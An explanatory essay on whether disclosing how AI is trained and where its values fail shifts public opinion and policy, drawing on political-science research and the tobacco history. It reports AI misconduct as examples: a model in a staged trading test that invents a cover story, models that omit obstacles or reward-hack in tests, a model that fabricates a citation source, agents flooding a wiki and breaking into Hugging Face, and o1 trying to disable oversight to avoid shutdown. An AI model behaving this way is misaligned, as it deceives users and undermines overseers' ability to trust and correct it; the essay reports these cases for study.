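# Does telling the public how AI is trained, and where its values go wrong, change opinion and policy?

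## What is disclosed about AI systems, and the steps from disclosure to policy

AI disclosure is the release of information about an AI system's training, values or behaviour to people outside the organisation that holds the information. It includes confidential reports to regulators or auditors, but it is public only when anyone can read the information. Much of the information comes from developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The rest comes from outside researchers, journalists, governments and the developers' own employees.

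One argument for disclosure is democratic. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, and few had any say in how it behaves. If citizens learn how developers train these systems and where the systems' values go wrong, they may form opinions, and governments and companies may then have to take notice. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice. The answer depends partly on what there is to know about an AI system.

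### How developers train a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It contains a network of simple processing units in layers, and the strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights are learned from data, not written by hand like the instructions in ordinary software.

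In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns language by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, as Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) explains for general readers. Given "The capital of France is", the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "Paris" slightly more likely, then repeats this for billions or trillions of other examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge but no fixed way of behaving, because the training text includes patient teachers and con men, and the prediction task rewards imitating any of them well.

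Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, mainly through three methods. Developers can show the model examples of good answers, thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), and train it to produce similar ones. They can also have people rank the model's answers, train a second model on those rankings to give any answer a single score, and adjust the first model until its answers score higher. For mathematics or programming, where software can check the result, they can reward correct results directly. Developers test the model between rounds and continue until it does roughly what they want.

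A developer can also write its values down and train a model towards the text. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and they give the document a crucial role in training. Posit infers that it is used mainly in post-training, where answers that fit the constitution count as successes. The document affects the model only through its weights. Training adjusts these to favour answers that fit the text, but does not install the text as a rule that the model must obey.

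Nobody can read a language model's values off its code. If a bank's software refuses loans to everyone under 21, an auditor can find the line responsible, but a language model has no such line, and researchers still understand little about how its weights produce a given answer. Developers therefore have to train a model before they can find out what values it has. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes adjusting a model to human preferences during post-training and then having testers attack the result, a practice called red-teaming. After release, OpenAI uses other AI models to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for moments when the user's mood worsens, because those are good places to look for misbehaviour.

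### Misalignment and deception

Value misalignment is a gap between the goals or values an AI system acts on and those that its developers, or the people it affects, intend. For example, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's perfect record which of the two it had learned.

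Definitions of misalignment differ in whose intentions count. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as conflict with the intentions of a system's developers and users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* added "specific communities, or society as a whole", depending on the context. OpenAI's definition, as reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, covers behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The choice of definition matters for disclosure because a model can do exactly what its developer wants and still harm a community. In that case, OpenAI would have nothing to report under its definition, while the 2026 wording leaves room to call the model misaligned.

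In this field, deception means behaviour by an AI system that tends to give people a false belief and serves the system's task or goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a staged example in which researchers gave a model a stock portfolio to manage, an email from a manager who wanted better results, and an insider tip about a profitable trade. When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes reasoned in writing that it could not admit to using the tip, and then made up a cover story.

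Whether the model "meant" to mislead anyone is a question that researchers can set aside. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects. A system emits a signal, and a person forms a belief from it and acts on that belief. The signal is deceptive if three things hold:

- the person's action brings the system an actual or potential gain;
- the action is reasonable, given what the person now believes;
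- the belief is at odds with the system's own.

Deception differs from "hallucination", the industry's word for made-up or unfaithful content caused by a lack of ability. A model that invents a book title because it has garbled its training data gains nothing from the reader's mistake.

It is harder to say whether an omission counts as deception, because definitions differ. *Lessons from a Chimp* ties deception to untrue information, while *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also counts strategic omissions and statements that are true but misleading. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models, of late 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Under the narrow definition this is poor reporting, but under the wide one it could be deception if the omission makes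 the work look more complete than it is and earns the model a better mark. A newspaper story that says AI deceives users and another that says no deception was found may therefore be describing the same behaviour under different definitions.

### Three questions inside the word "values"

People tend to treat three questions about an AI system's values as one, but a disclosure can answer any one of them without answering the others.

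A model specification, such as Anthropic's constitution, is a developer's published statement of how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and gives four reasons why the models fall short. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and it can't cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation, which is the coin problem again. Anthropic likewise concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. In the document's preface, in the copy posted by Currier (2026) in *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*, Anthropic promises to be open about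 the gaps, for example in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models.

OpenAI released a set of test scenarios for measuring how the model behaves, together with its account of the specification. The scenarios are meant to cover as many of the specification's claims as possible with a small number of prompts. A good score would show that the model does what OpenAI asked in those scenarios.

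No score can determine whose values count as "human values". OpenAI accepts that moral questions often have no answer everyone agrees on, and that making a model more intelligent does not settle which trade-offs to make. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the specification, the model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first is a violation. OpenAI's reason is intellectual freedom, but a doctor on a lung ward might want the opposite. A model that passed this test every time would be perfectly aligned with OpenAI and still act on a value that many people reject.

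The phrase "human preferences" obscures a similar choice, since the preferences are those of whichever people ranked the answers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that a company's goals can diverge from those of the communities it relies on even when no model malfunctions. It draws on the journalist Karen Hao's account of Kenyan workers who labelled "toxic" data for OpenAI. The argument is more about power than software, and testing could not confirm or refute it. A contributor to the legal-affairs site Lawfare asked what the constitution means for the average user or the average person anywhere, and found the answer unclear for now.

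### Four kinds of disclosure

Documents are the most deliberate kind of disclosure. Model specifications state how a developer intends its models to behave. System cards, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* explains, describe how a developer tested a model, what its limits are and where it could cause problems. Developers choose most of what goes into these documents, within what the law requires, but they do not always choose when the documents become public. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recalls that a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an internal document about its values late in 2025, before Anthropic had published it. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and released the full constitution in January 2026. The text runs to more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments), the length of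 a short book. Even long documents can leave a good deal out. OpenAI's specification, for example, describes the behaviour the company wants but deliberately omits the training recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public knows little about how developers build and test most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

Test results measure how often a model does something under set conditions. Developers publish some in system cards, and others come from outside groups. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers can use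 figures like these to compare how models behave, which they cannot do with a specification. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did, meaning that it more often shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could therefore reflect honest work or could partly reflect its ability to recognise tests, and readers cannot tell which from the rates alone.

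On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six incident reports, each describing a single event, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how staff can flag a case and how the company decides whether to disclose it. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, describes an incident from October 2025, when OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. The model failed to find what it needed, uploaded a file of its own to a hosting site, and then tried to cite that file as a source. Researchers staged a temptation in the stock portfolio case, but nobody did here, which makes this incident more informative about ordinary use. It doesn't show how often such behavior occurs, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat it as if it did (Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). The company aims to publish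 simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no deadline for complex ones.

Outsiders sometimes disclose an AI system's behavior before its developer does. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode.

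The last kind of disclosure is a warning from an insider or an expert. In September 2026 Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down. Warnings are short and easy to grasp, and they come from people who have seen things others have not. But they convey a judgement, and listeners have to decide how far to trust the person making it. Other prominent people told the public the opposite. The Indian Express lists President Donald Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks among those who think AI needs no new laws to be safe.

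### From disclosure to outcome

Suppose a developer reports that one of its models hid a mistake from a user. For that report to change a law through public opinion, seven things have to happen in sequence.

1. People hear of it, most of them through a headline or a friend.
2. They understand it, including the fact that one incident does not show how common the behaviour is.
3. They change a belief, perhaps about how far they can trust what an AI system tells them.
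4. They change a policy preference. Someone can accept that models hide mistakes and still oppose regulation, out of distrust of government or fear of falling behind China.
5. They give the issue weight. Political scientists call this salience: how much an issue matters to people next to, say, rent or health care. A voter can favour strict AI rules and never vote on them.
6. They act, by voting, writing to a representative, joining a campaign or dropping a product.
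7. They meet an institution that responds, such as a legislature with a bill before it or a regulator with the power to investigate.

The losses along the way multiply. Here is an invented example. Say 60% of the population hears of a disclosure and half of those people understand it. Among the ones who understand it, support for compulsory safety testing rises by 10 percentage points. Everyone else stays put. Support in the whole population then rises by

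0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 points.

For a poll of 1,000 respondents with opinion split evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or roughly 3.1 points either way. The margin on the difference between two such polls, one before a disclosure and one after, is about 4.4 points. So a disclosure could persuade many people without producing a detectable change in the polls, and a 3-point jump after a scandal could be entirely sampling error.

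By the same arithmetic, a survey experiment can find a larger effect than a poll does. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Everybody in the informed group hears the information, so the 0.6 drops out and the effect in the example is 5 points. If the text is also clear enough for everybody to understand, the effect is 10 points. The later steps reduce the effect. If only one in ten of the people who changed their minds would let the issue decide their vote, the 3 people in every 100 fall to 0.3.

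These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and the multiplication is a simplification. It assumes that people who hear the news are typical. Those who follow AI closely may have already made up their minds, in which case 10 points is too high. The calculation also leaves out people who don't hear the news but take their cue from a party or friend who did, which would make 3 points too low.

Disclosure can also lead to change without shifting mass opinion, by influencing officials or developers. A regulator who reads an incident report can open an inquiry without majority support, and a legislator's aide who understands a system card may have more influence than thousands of people who have heard of it. OpenAI has said that it is working on ways to report misalignment incidents directly to the US government. Developers may change their conduct because a disclosure embarrasses them, alarms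 their own staff or gives a rival an advantage. The Nightingale Collective published its report on the wiki on 4 September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and promised to produce reporting standards. The standards followed on 16 September, twelve days after the report and far too soon for voters to have had much influence. The report was not the only pressure on OpenAI, which already faced criticism over an agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

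Disagreements about disclosure are mostly about which of these steps and routes work. Some people believe that citizens who know how developers train AI, and where its values go wrong, will demand better rules and get them. Sceptics answer that information rarely changes opinion, and that policy seldom changes even when opinion does. Others expect disclosure to work through regulators, auditors and other expert users, who can act on details that most people will never read. Some think that publishing this information is itself harmful, and that in some cases the harm is great enough to make confidential reporting the better choice.

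## The case that an informed public can steer AI

Supporters of public disclosure start from a familiar democratic idea, that people who have to live with a decision should have some control over it. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. People who bear a serious risk from a technology are entitled to a say in how it develops.
2. They can't use that say without the facts about the risk.
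3. Developers hold most of those facts and have interests that diverge from the public's, so they will not reliably volunteer them.
4. Elected governments respond when enough people care about an issue.

If all this is right, governments should require developers to publish the facts, and citizens who learn them will be able to steer the technology. But the argument also needs an assumption missing from the list, that people who learn the facts will start to care. That assumption may be false, since someone could read every system card and feel the same as before.

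### A duty to inform, even if nothing changes

A person can believe that developers owe the public this information and still doubt that it will change any law. Surgeons have to tell patients about the risks of an operation, and if a study found that these warnings never changed a decision, few people would conclude that surgeons could stop giving them. Likewise, if polls show no change in opinion after a disclosure, that is no evidence that developers should have withheld the information.

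This right-to-know argument doesn't depend on any prediction about voters or governments, so data on opinion can't refute it. But a patient can refuse the operation, whereas nobody can individually opt out of the risk that someone else's AI agent will break into their hospital's records. People can only refuse that risk collectively, through law, so a right to information is worth much less if governments ignore what informed people want. The argument also leaves open how much detail developers owe the public, and what should happen when publishing a detail would endanger other people.

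### Dewey's theory of the public

Anyone who claims that disclosure works has to explain how information gives people power. The American philosopher John Dewey offered an explanation in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He started from the effects of private dealings on people who took no part in them. When those effects are serious and lasting enough to need control, the people affected form what he called a public, and they need officials to look after their shared interest. Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI test that led to a break-in on its platform, so in Dewey's terms it belonged to a public that the test created.

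People can belong to such a public without knowing it, because they may feel an effect without knowing its cause or that thousands of others feel it too. Dewey therefore held that there can be "no public without full publicity in respect to all consequences which concern it". People need information to recognise that they share a problem, and they can't organise until they do.

Dewey thought citizens need only judge how experts' knowledge bears on their common concerns, not become experts themselves. He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. On this view, someone can decide whether a chatbot that hides its mistakes is acceptable without knowing how post-training works.

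Dewey's shoe analogy is an awkward fit for AI deception, however, because people don't notice when a model has successfully deceived them. That makes disclosure more necessary, but it also means that users learn less from their own experience than the analogy suggests.

Dewey also gives little support to the idea that publishing documents is enough. He was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary citizens could direct policy. Dewey thought citizens mainly lacked community rather than information, and that they had to discuss the facts with one another before they could act as a public. A 35,000-token constitution on a company website meets only a small part of that requirement.

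### What people would want if they knew more

Political scientists have tried to estimate what a population would want if everyone in it were well informed. They call the results "enlightened preferences". The usual method needs a survey that asks people about a policy, records characteristics such as income and education, and includes a short quiz on politics. Researchers then fit an equation of roughly this form:

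chance of supporting the policy = f(a + b × knowledge + c × characteristics + d × knowledge × characteristics)

Here f turns the total into a probability, and the last term allows the effect of knowledge to differ between groups, such as rich and poor people. The researchers then set everyone's quiz score to the maximum, keep their other characteristics the same, and recalculate support.

In an invented example, half of a country has low incomes and half has high incomes. In the low-income half, 30% of people are well informed about politics, and a law on AI testing has the support of 70% of the informed and 50% of the uninformed. In the high-income half, 70% are well informed, and the law has the support of 50% of the informed and 40% of the uninformed. Actual support is 56% in the low-income half and 47% in the high-income half, or 51.5% overall. If everyone thought like the informed people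 in their own income group, support would be 60%. An ordinary poll would understate this enlightened support by 8.5 points, partly because the low-income group favors the law more but is less informed.

An analysis of American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 found that gaps in knowledge can seriously distort measures of public opinion, making the public look too progressive on some issues and too conservative on others. So people who favour disclosure because they expect it to build support for strict AI laws can't assume it will.

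A weakness of the method is that people who do well on political quizzes differ from other people in ways that surveys don't record, such as how much they enjoy politics or which news they follow. So giving uninformed people the facts might not make them think like well-informed people.

The political scientist Martin Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, avoided part of this problem by combining ordinary survey analysis with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen respondents receive a fact. He also studied knowledge of specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Quizzes usually test general political knowledge, and someone can know a great deal about Congress without knowing these facts.

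He found that these facts significantly influenced political judgements, and that not knowing them led many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise have held. Measures of general knowledge did not adequately capture the effect. It was largest among the people who already knew most about politics, apparently because they could see what a new fact implied.

This is some of the best evidence that facts change minds, and it suggests that disclosing a specific fact could matter more than general education about AI. But crime and foreign aid are easy cases. Voters already have views on both, and they can fairly easily see how a falling crime rate bears on the need for more prisons. It is much harder to know what to conclude from the fact that a model often recognises when it is being tested. And if specific facts help knowledgeable people most, disclosure could widen the gap between those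 who follow AI and those who don't.

Wrong beliefs are a further difficulty. *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, a study of attitudes to welfare by Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, distinguished people who lack a fact from people who confidently believe a false one. It found that such false beliefs can shift a whole population's preferences far from where they would otherwise be, which makes accurate information more valuable, but that they also make it harder to teach people the facts. Someone who is sure that programmers write a chatbot's values in line by line may therefore be harder to inform than someone who has never thought about it.

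### Who makes the case about AI

Those who want the public to know more about AI disagree about what people most need to know. In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop its development. The campaign group ControlAI also centres its message on extinction. It briefs lawmakers and asks members of the public to contact their representatives.

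Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, has put more weight on access to information inside companies. That year he and other current and former employees of AI companies signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. He and the policy writer Dean Ball also proposed requiring developers to disclose dangerous new capabilities and the goals and values they are trying to train into their models. Ball is wary of heavy regulation, so people can support this kind of disclosure without wanting AI development to stop.

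Some leaders of AI companies have also asked for disclosure rules. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a national standard that would make developers of the most capable models publish how they test for and address serious risks. Such a rule would bind his competitors but require relatively little new work from Anthropic, which already published much of this material. That is a reason to look closely at the details of his proposal, though it could still be a good one.

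The disagreement about content affects what the public is likely to conclude. A reader who learns that a model cheated in 4% of test cases and its successor in 1% might decide that developers have the problem under control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that would be a dangerous mistake, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to a system that is smarter than its testers. A non-expert who hears only about extinction can easily understand the claim, but has almost no way to check it and must decide which experts to trust.

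### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco is a useful test of the case because it has most of the same features: a popular product, a hidden risk, companies with a reason to hide it, and decades of polling. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the polls. In June 1954, 90% of Americans told Gallup they had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it did.

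The evidence was already strong. That same month the American Cancer Society announced results from a study of 180,000 older men, in which heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. But according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), executives of the major tobacco companies met in December 1953 and agreed on a joint strategy they would follow for decades, which included funding their own research organisation and casting doubt on the science.

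The Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health spokesman, published his first major report on smoking in January 1964. In Gallup polls of about 1,600 people each, belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 53% in July 1963 to 62% in March 1964. If the samples were random, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the rise. But belief had also risen from 44% to 55% between 1958 and 1959, then fallen to 47% by 1962. The stronger sign that 1964 mattered is that belief kept rising afterwards, to 71% in 1971 and 81% in 1977.

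The law changed more slowly. The table lists the polls that Duch and colleagues collected alongside the dates from Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, a review of the same history for Gallup.

| Poll | Believed smoking causes lung cancer | Next step in law or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39% | No federal warning label for another 11 years |
| March 1964 | 62% | Congress requires a warning on packets (1965) |
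| July 1969 | 67% | Cigarette advertising on radio and television ends (1971) |
| April 1972 | 71% | Arizona becomes the first state to restrict smoking in public places (1973) |
| June 1987 | 87% | Smoking ban on domestic flights of under two hours (1988) |

Health information at first did little to make people quit smoking. American Heritage reports that many smokers quit in the first weeks after the 1964 report but relapsed in March, and that cigarette sales set records in 1965 and 1966. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972, then fell to 28% by 1989. Blizzard suggests that restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public may have achieved more than health education.

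This helps the case for an informed public more than it hurts it, because steering a technology means changing the rules as well as one's own habits. The share of adults who wanted smoking allowed in fewer places rose from 52% in 1964 to 70% in 1975, even though the rules had tightened in between. But one country's history can't show that public belief caused the laws. Congress acted only a year after the 1964 report and may have been responding more to the scientists than to voters.

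The companies' internal papers came out much later, when two legal settlements in 1998, one with Minnesota and another with most other states, led to the release of about 70 million pages. By then most of the public already knew about the disease, since 94% of Americans had believed in the link to lung cancer in 1990. The papers added evidence that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm while they publicly denied it. This evidence was most directly useful in court, where it made suing affordable for individual smokers. Even so, exposure did not make the companies consistent. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on a new website that smoking causes disease, but it went on claiming in trials that nobody could prove it.

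Advocates of AI transparency have drawn on this history. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and it uses tobacco as one of its main case studies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that AI developers, like the tobacco companies, know more about the risks of their products than anyone else does, and that policymakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. They say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of having the same motives.

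They also conclude from the case that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available. Independent experts therefore have to check what companies claim. A government can also respond to public concern with a law that makes a better one harder to pass. Tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild line on the 1965 warning label, and weak federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states.

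### Acting before anyone has counted the deaths

The obvious objection to the tobacco analogy is that scientists could compare smokers with non-smokers and report how many more had died. AI misalignment has produced troubling test results and some real break-ins, but few if any deaths that researchers can clearly attribute to it. If mortality studies took a decade to persuade a bare majority about cigarettes, incident reports about AI agents may persuade far fewer people. That may be reasonable, since a behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of harm than a death.

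Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments can act on evidence before harm occurs. The effects of a nuclear weapon, for example, can be predicted reliably without watching one explode. For AI, they cite tests, including one in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when researchers led it to believe that it would be shut down. They accept that such results probably show no immediate danger, but argue that the chance to set good rules early may not last. Smoking also gives a reason not to wait, because the deaths it caused came several decades after people took up the habit. The argument is even stronger for people who fear extinction, because nobody would be alive to act on the evidence.

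Their best example of a correct early warning is climate change. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and Exxon researchers later projected global warming quite accurately while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. So a forecast can deserve action long before the damage is visible. But the example is less encouraging about public steering, because governments took decades to act even though the warning did not depend on Exxon's files. Academic scientists were making similar projections at the time.

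## The case that information rarely changes opinion or policy

Sceptics about disclosure think that expert warnings usually get a slow response, as they have on climate change. They argue that learning a fact changes most people's policy views very little, and that those views have little effect on governments unless people care enough to vote or campaign on them.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that the public disagrees with experts mainly because it lacks knowledge. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, trace it to surveys of the 1980s, which found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. Scientists at the time feared that public suspicion would cost them funding, and the model implied that education would remove that suspicion. Campaigners for AI disclosure usually hope to make people more worried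 about a technology, not less, but some of them also assume that people who learned what the experts know would come to agree with the experts.

The best-known critic of this view is the British sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Rain had left radioactive caesium on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of local sheep. Its scientists, who had clay soils in mind, expected the restrictions to last about three weeks. On some farms they lasted for years, because sheep keep absorbing caesium for much longer on peaty upland soil. The farmers who stopped trusting the advice did so because it had been wrong, not because they had misunderstood it.

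In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne took as given that people accept scientific advice mainly when they trust the institutions behind it, and argued that this trust depends on the relationships and identities that people feel the advice affects. Wynne (2008) later asked whether such disputes are about knowledge at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. A citizen might understand post-training well and still object to a private company deciding how a chatbot talks to children, and a clearer explanation would not answer that objection.

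Wynne studied a single case, while Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model on 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Respondents took a science quiz, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and answered questions about their attitudes to science or particular technologies. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the average correlation between knowledge and favourable attitudes was 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

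A correlation of 0.08 is tiny. Knowledge would account for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes, since 0.08 squared is 0.0064. If researchers picked two people at random, the one who knew more science would also have the more favourable attitude between 52 and 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve.

The link between general knowledge and attitudes was stronger for science as a whole, at 0.14, and close to zero for genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology predicted views on modified food better than general science knowledge did, though still weakly. This fits Gilens's finding that general knowledge is a poor guide to the effect of specific facts. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries.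 But surveys like these can't show how far a new fact would change someone's mind, partly because people who already like science may learn more of it.

### Correcting people's facts

Experiments can come closer to an answer. The welfare study by Kuklinski and colleagues, which distinguished false beliefs from ignorance, included one in a telephone survey of 1,160 Illinois residents. Interviewers told about 300 randomly chosen people six facts about welfare, such as how much a family on welfare received and what share of the federal budget the payments took. Another group heard none of these facts. Both groups then said whether they supported cutting welfare and limiting payments to two years.

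A third group did badly on a quiz about the same facts. Ninety percent got the budget share wrong, and on most questions the errors made welfare look worse than it was. Yet the policy views of people who heard the facts did not detectably differ from those of people who heard nothing. If facts drove policy views, the people who heard them should have been more favourable to welfare.

The interviewers did not check whether people believed the six facts, so some may have accepted them without changing their opinions, and others may have barely listened. A smaller experiment with university students suggests that presentation matters. Each student guessed what share of the national budget went to welfare and then gave the share they would prefer, which was usually lower. The researchers immediately told about half of them the true share, which for most was even lower than the one they preferred.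 These students then expressed more support for welfare spending than the others. But the two groups had only 34 and 32 students, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments, run over 11 years, in which some Americans read the correct size of the immigrant population and others did not. Americans greatly overestimate this number. In one study their average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. Sides wrote in Good Authority, a politics website, that in one experiment people's estimates fell by 6 points after they read the correct figure, and by 11 points when the researchers explicitly corrected a guess. Although people absorbed the fact, their views on immigration did not consistently change.

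An earlier draft of the study, by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), gives detailed results for four experiments. People rated their preferred level of immigration from 1 (increase it a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). The table compares people who received the correct figure with people who only guessed, so a positive number means that those who received it wanted less immigration.

| Survey | How people received the figure | Difference on the five-point scale |
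|---|---|---|
| 2006 | After making a guess | +0.24 |
| 2008 | Without guessing | −0.29 |
| 2010 (Knowledge Networks) | Without guessing | +0.23 |
| 2010 (YouGov) | Without guessing | +0.04 |

These results point in different directions. Combining the two 2010 surveys gives a difference of 0.10, with a 95% margin of about 0.14 either way, so any shift in favour of immigration was probably no larger than about 0.04 of a point. For comparison, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by 0.58 in one of those surveys.

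Hopkins and colleagues suggest that researchers may have had cause and effect backwards, and that people may give high estimates of the number of immigrants because they already oppose immigration. Correcting the estimate would then leave the reason for their opposition unchanged. Similarly, someone who distrusts technology companies might guess that chatbots lie constantly, and might still distrust the companies after learning the true rate.

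The effect also depends on which fact people are told. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare, and again found little effect. But Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, raised support for more open policies by describing how hard it is to immigrate legally, perhaps because many people who want immigrants to "come legally" assume that they can, so this fact weakens a reason they actually have for opposing such policies.

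### Lippmann and the use of cues

These results would probably not have surprised Walter Lippmann, the journalist whom Dewey was answering. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he attacked the ideal of an "omnicompetent" citizen who can form a sound opinion on every public question. He argued that people with jobs and families have little time for public affairs, that even an expert on banking is a novice on sewers, and that new problems arise faster than schools could teach about them.

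Lippmann left the public a small role. He thought outsiders can't judge the substance of a technical dispute, but can sometimes see whether the people involved are following a settled rule or doing as they please, and can back one side accordingly. A voter may not know whether 4% is an acceptable rate of cheating in an AI test, but could notice that a company had broken a promise to publish its results. This use of disclosure is more modest than Dewey's and requires the public to know much less.

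People who can't judge an issue for themselves often adopt the view of a leader or group they trust, which political scientists call cue-taking. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had students read about a generous or a strict welfare policy. Students who weren't told which party supported the policy judged it by its contents. Those who were told mostly sided with their own party, even when it backed a policy they would otherwise have disliked, and they believed they had judged the policy on its merits.

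Cues do not make facts irrelevant. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a written discussion among political scientists, James Druckman points to experiments in which a message's content still mattered when people also had cues from their party. Cues can also spread a disclosure's effect, because a politician who changes position after reading it may bring along supporters who never heard of it. But the outcome then depends more on the politician than on what the public knows.

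The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that even knowledgeable people tend to keep to their group's views. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their science knowledge and numerical reasoning. The average rating was 3.15 among people who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference, and 7.4 among people with more egalitarian and communal values.

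The gap was largest among people who did best on the tests, but it should have been smallest among them if poor understanding caused this disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical group (−0.12). The researchers found a similar pattern for nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues think both groups are protecting their social lives. An oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose the goodwill of his coworkers, while his opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. He therefore has more to lose by disagreeing with his coworkers than by being wrong, and scientific knowledge makes him better at finding reasons to agree with them.

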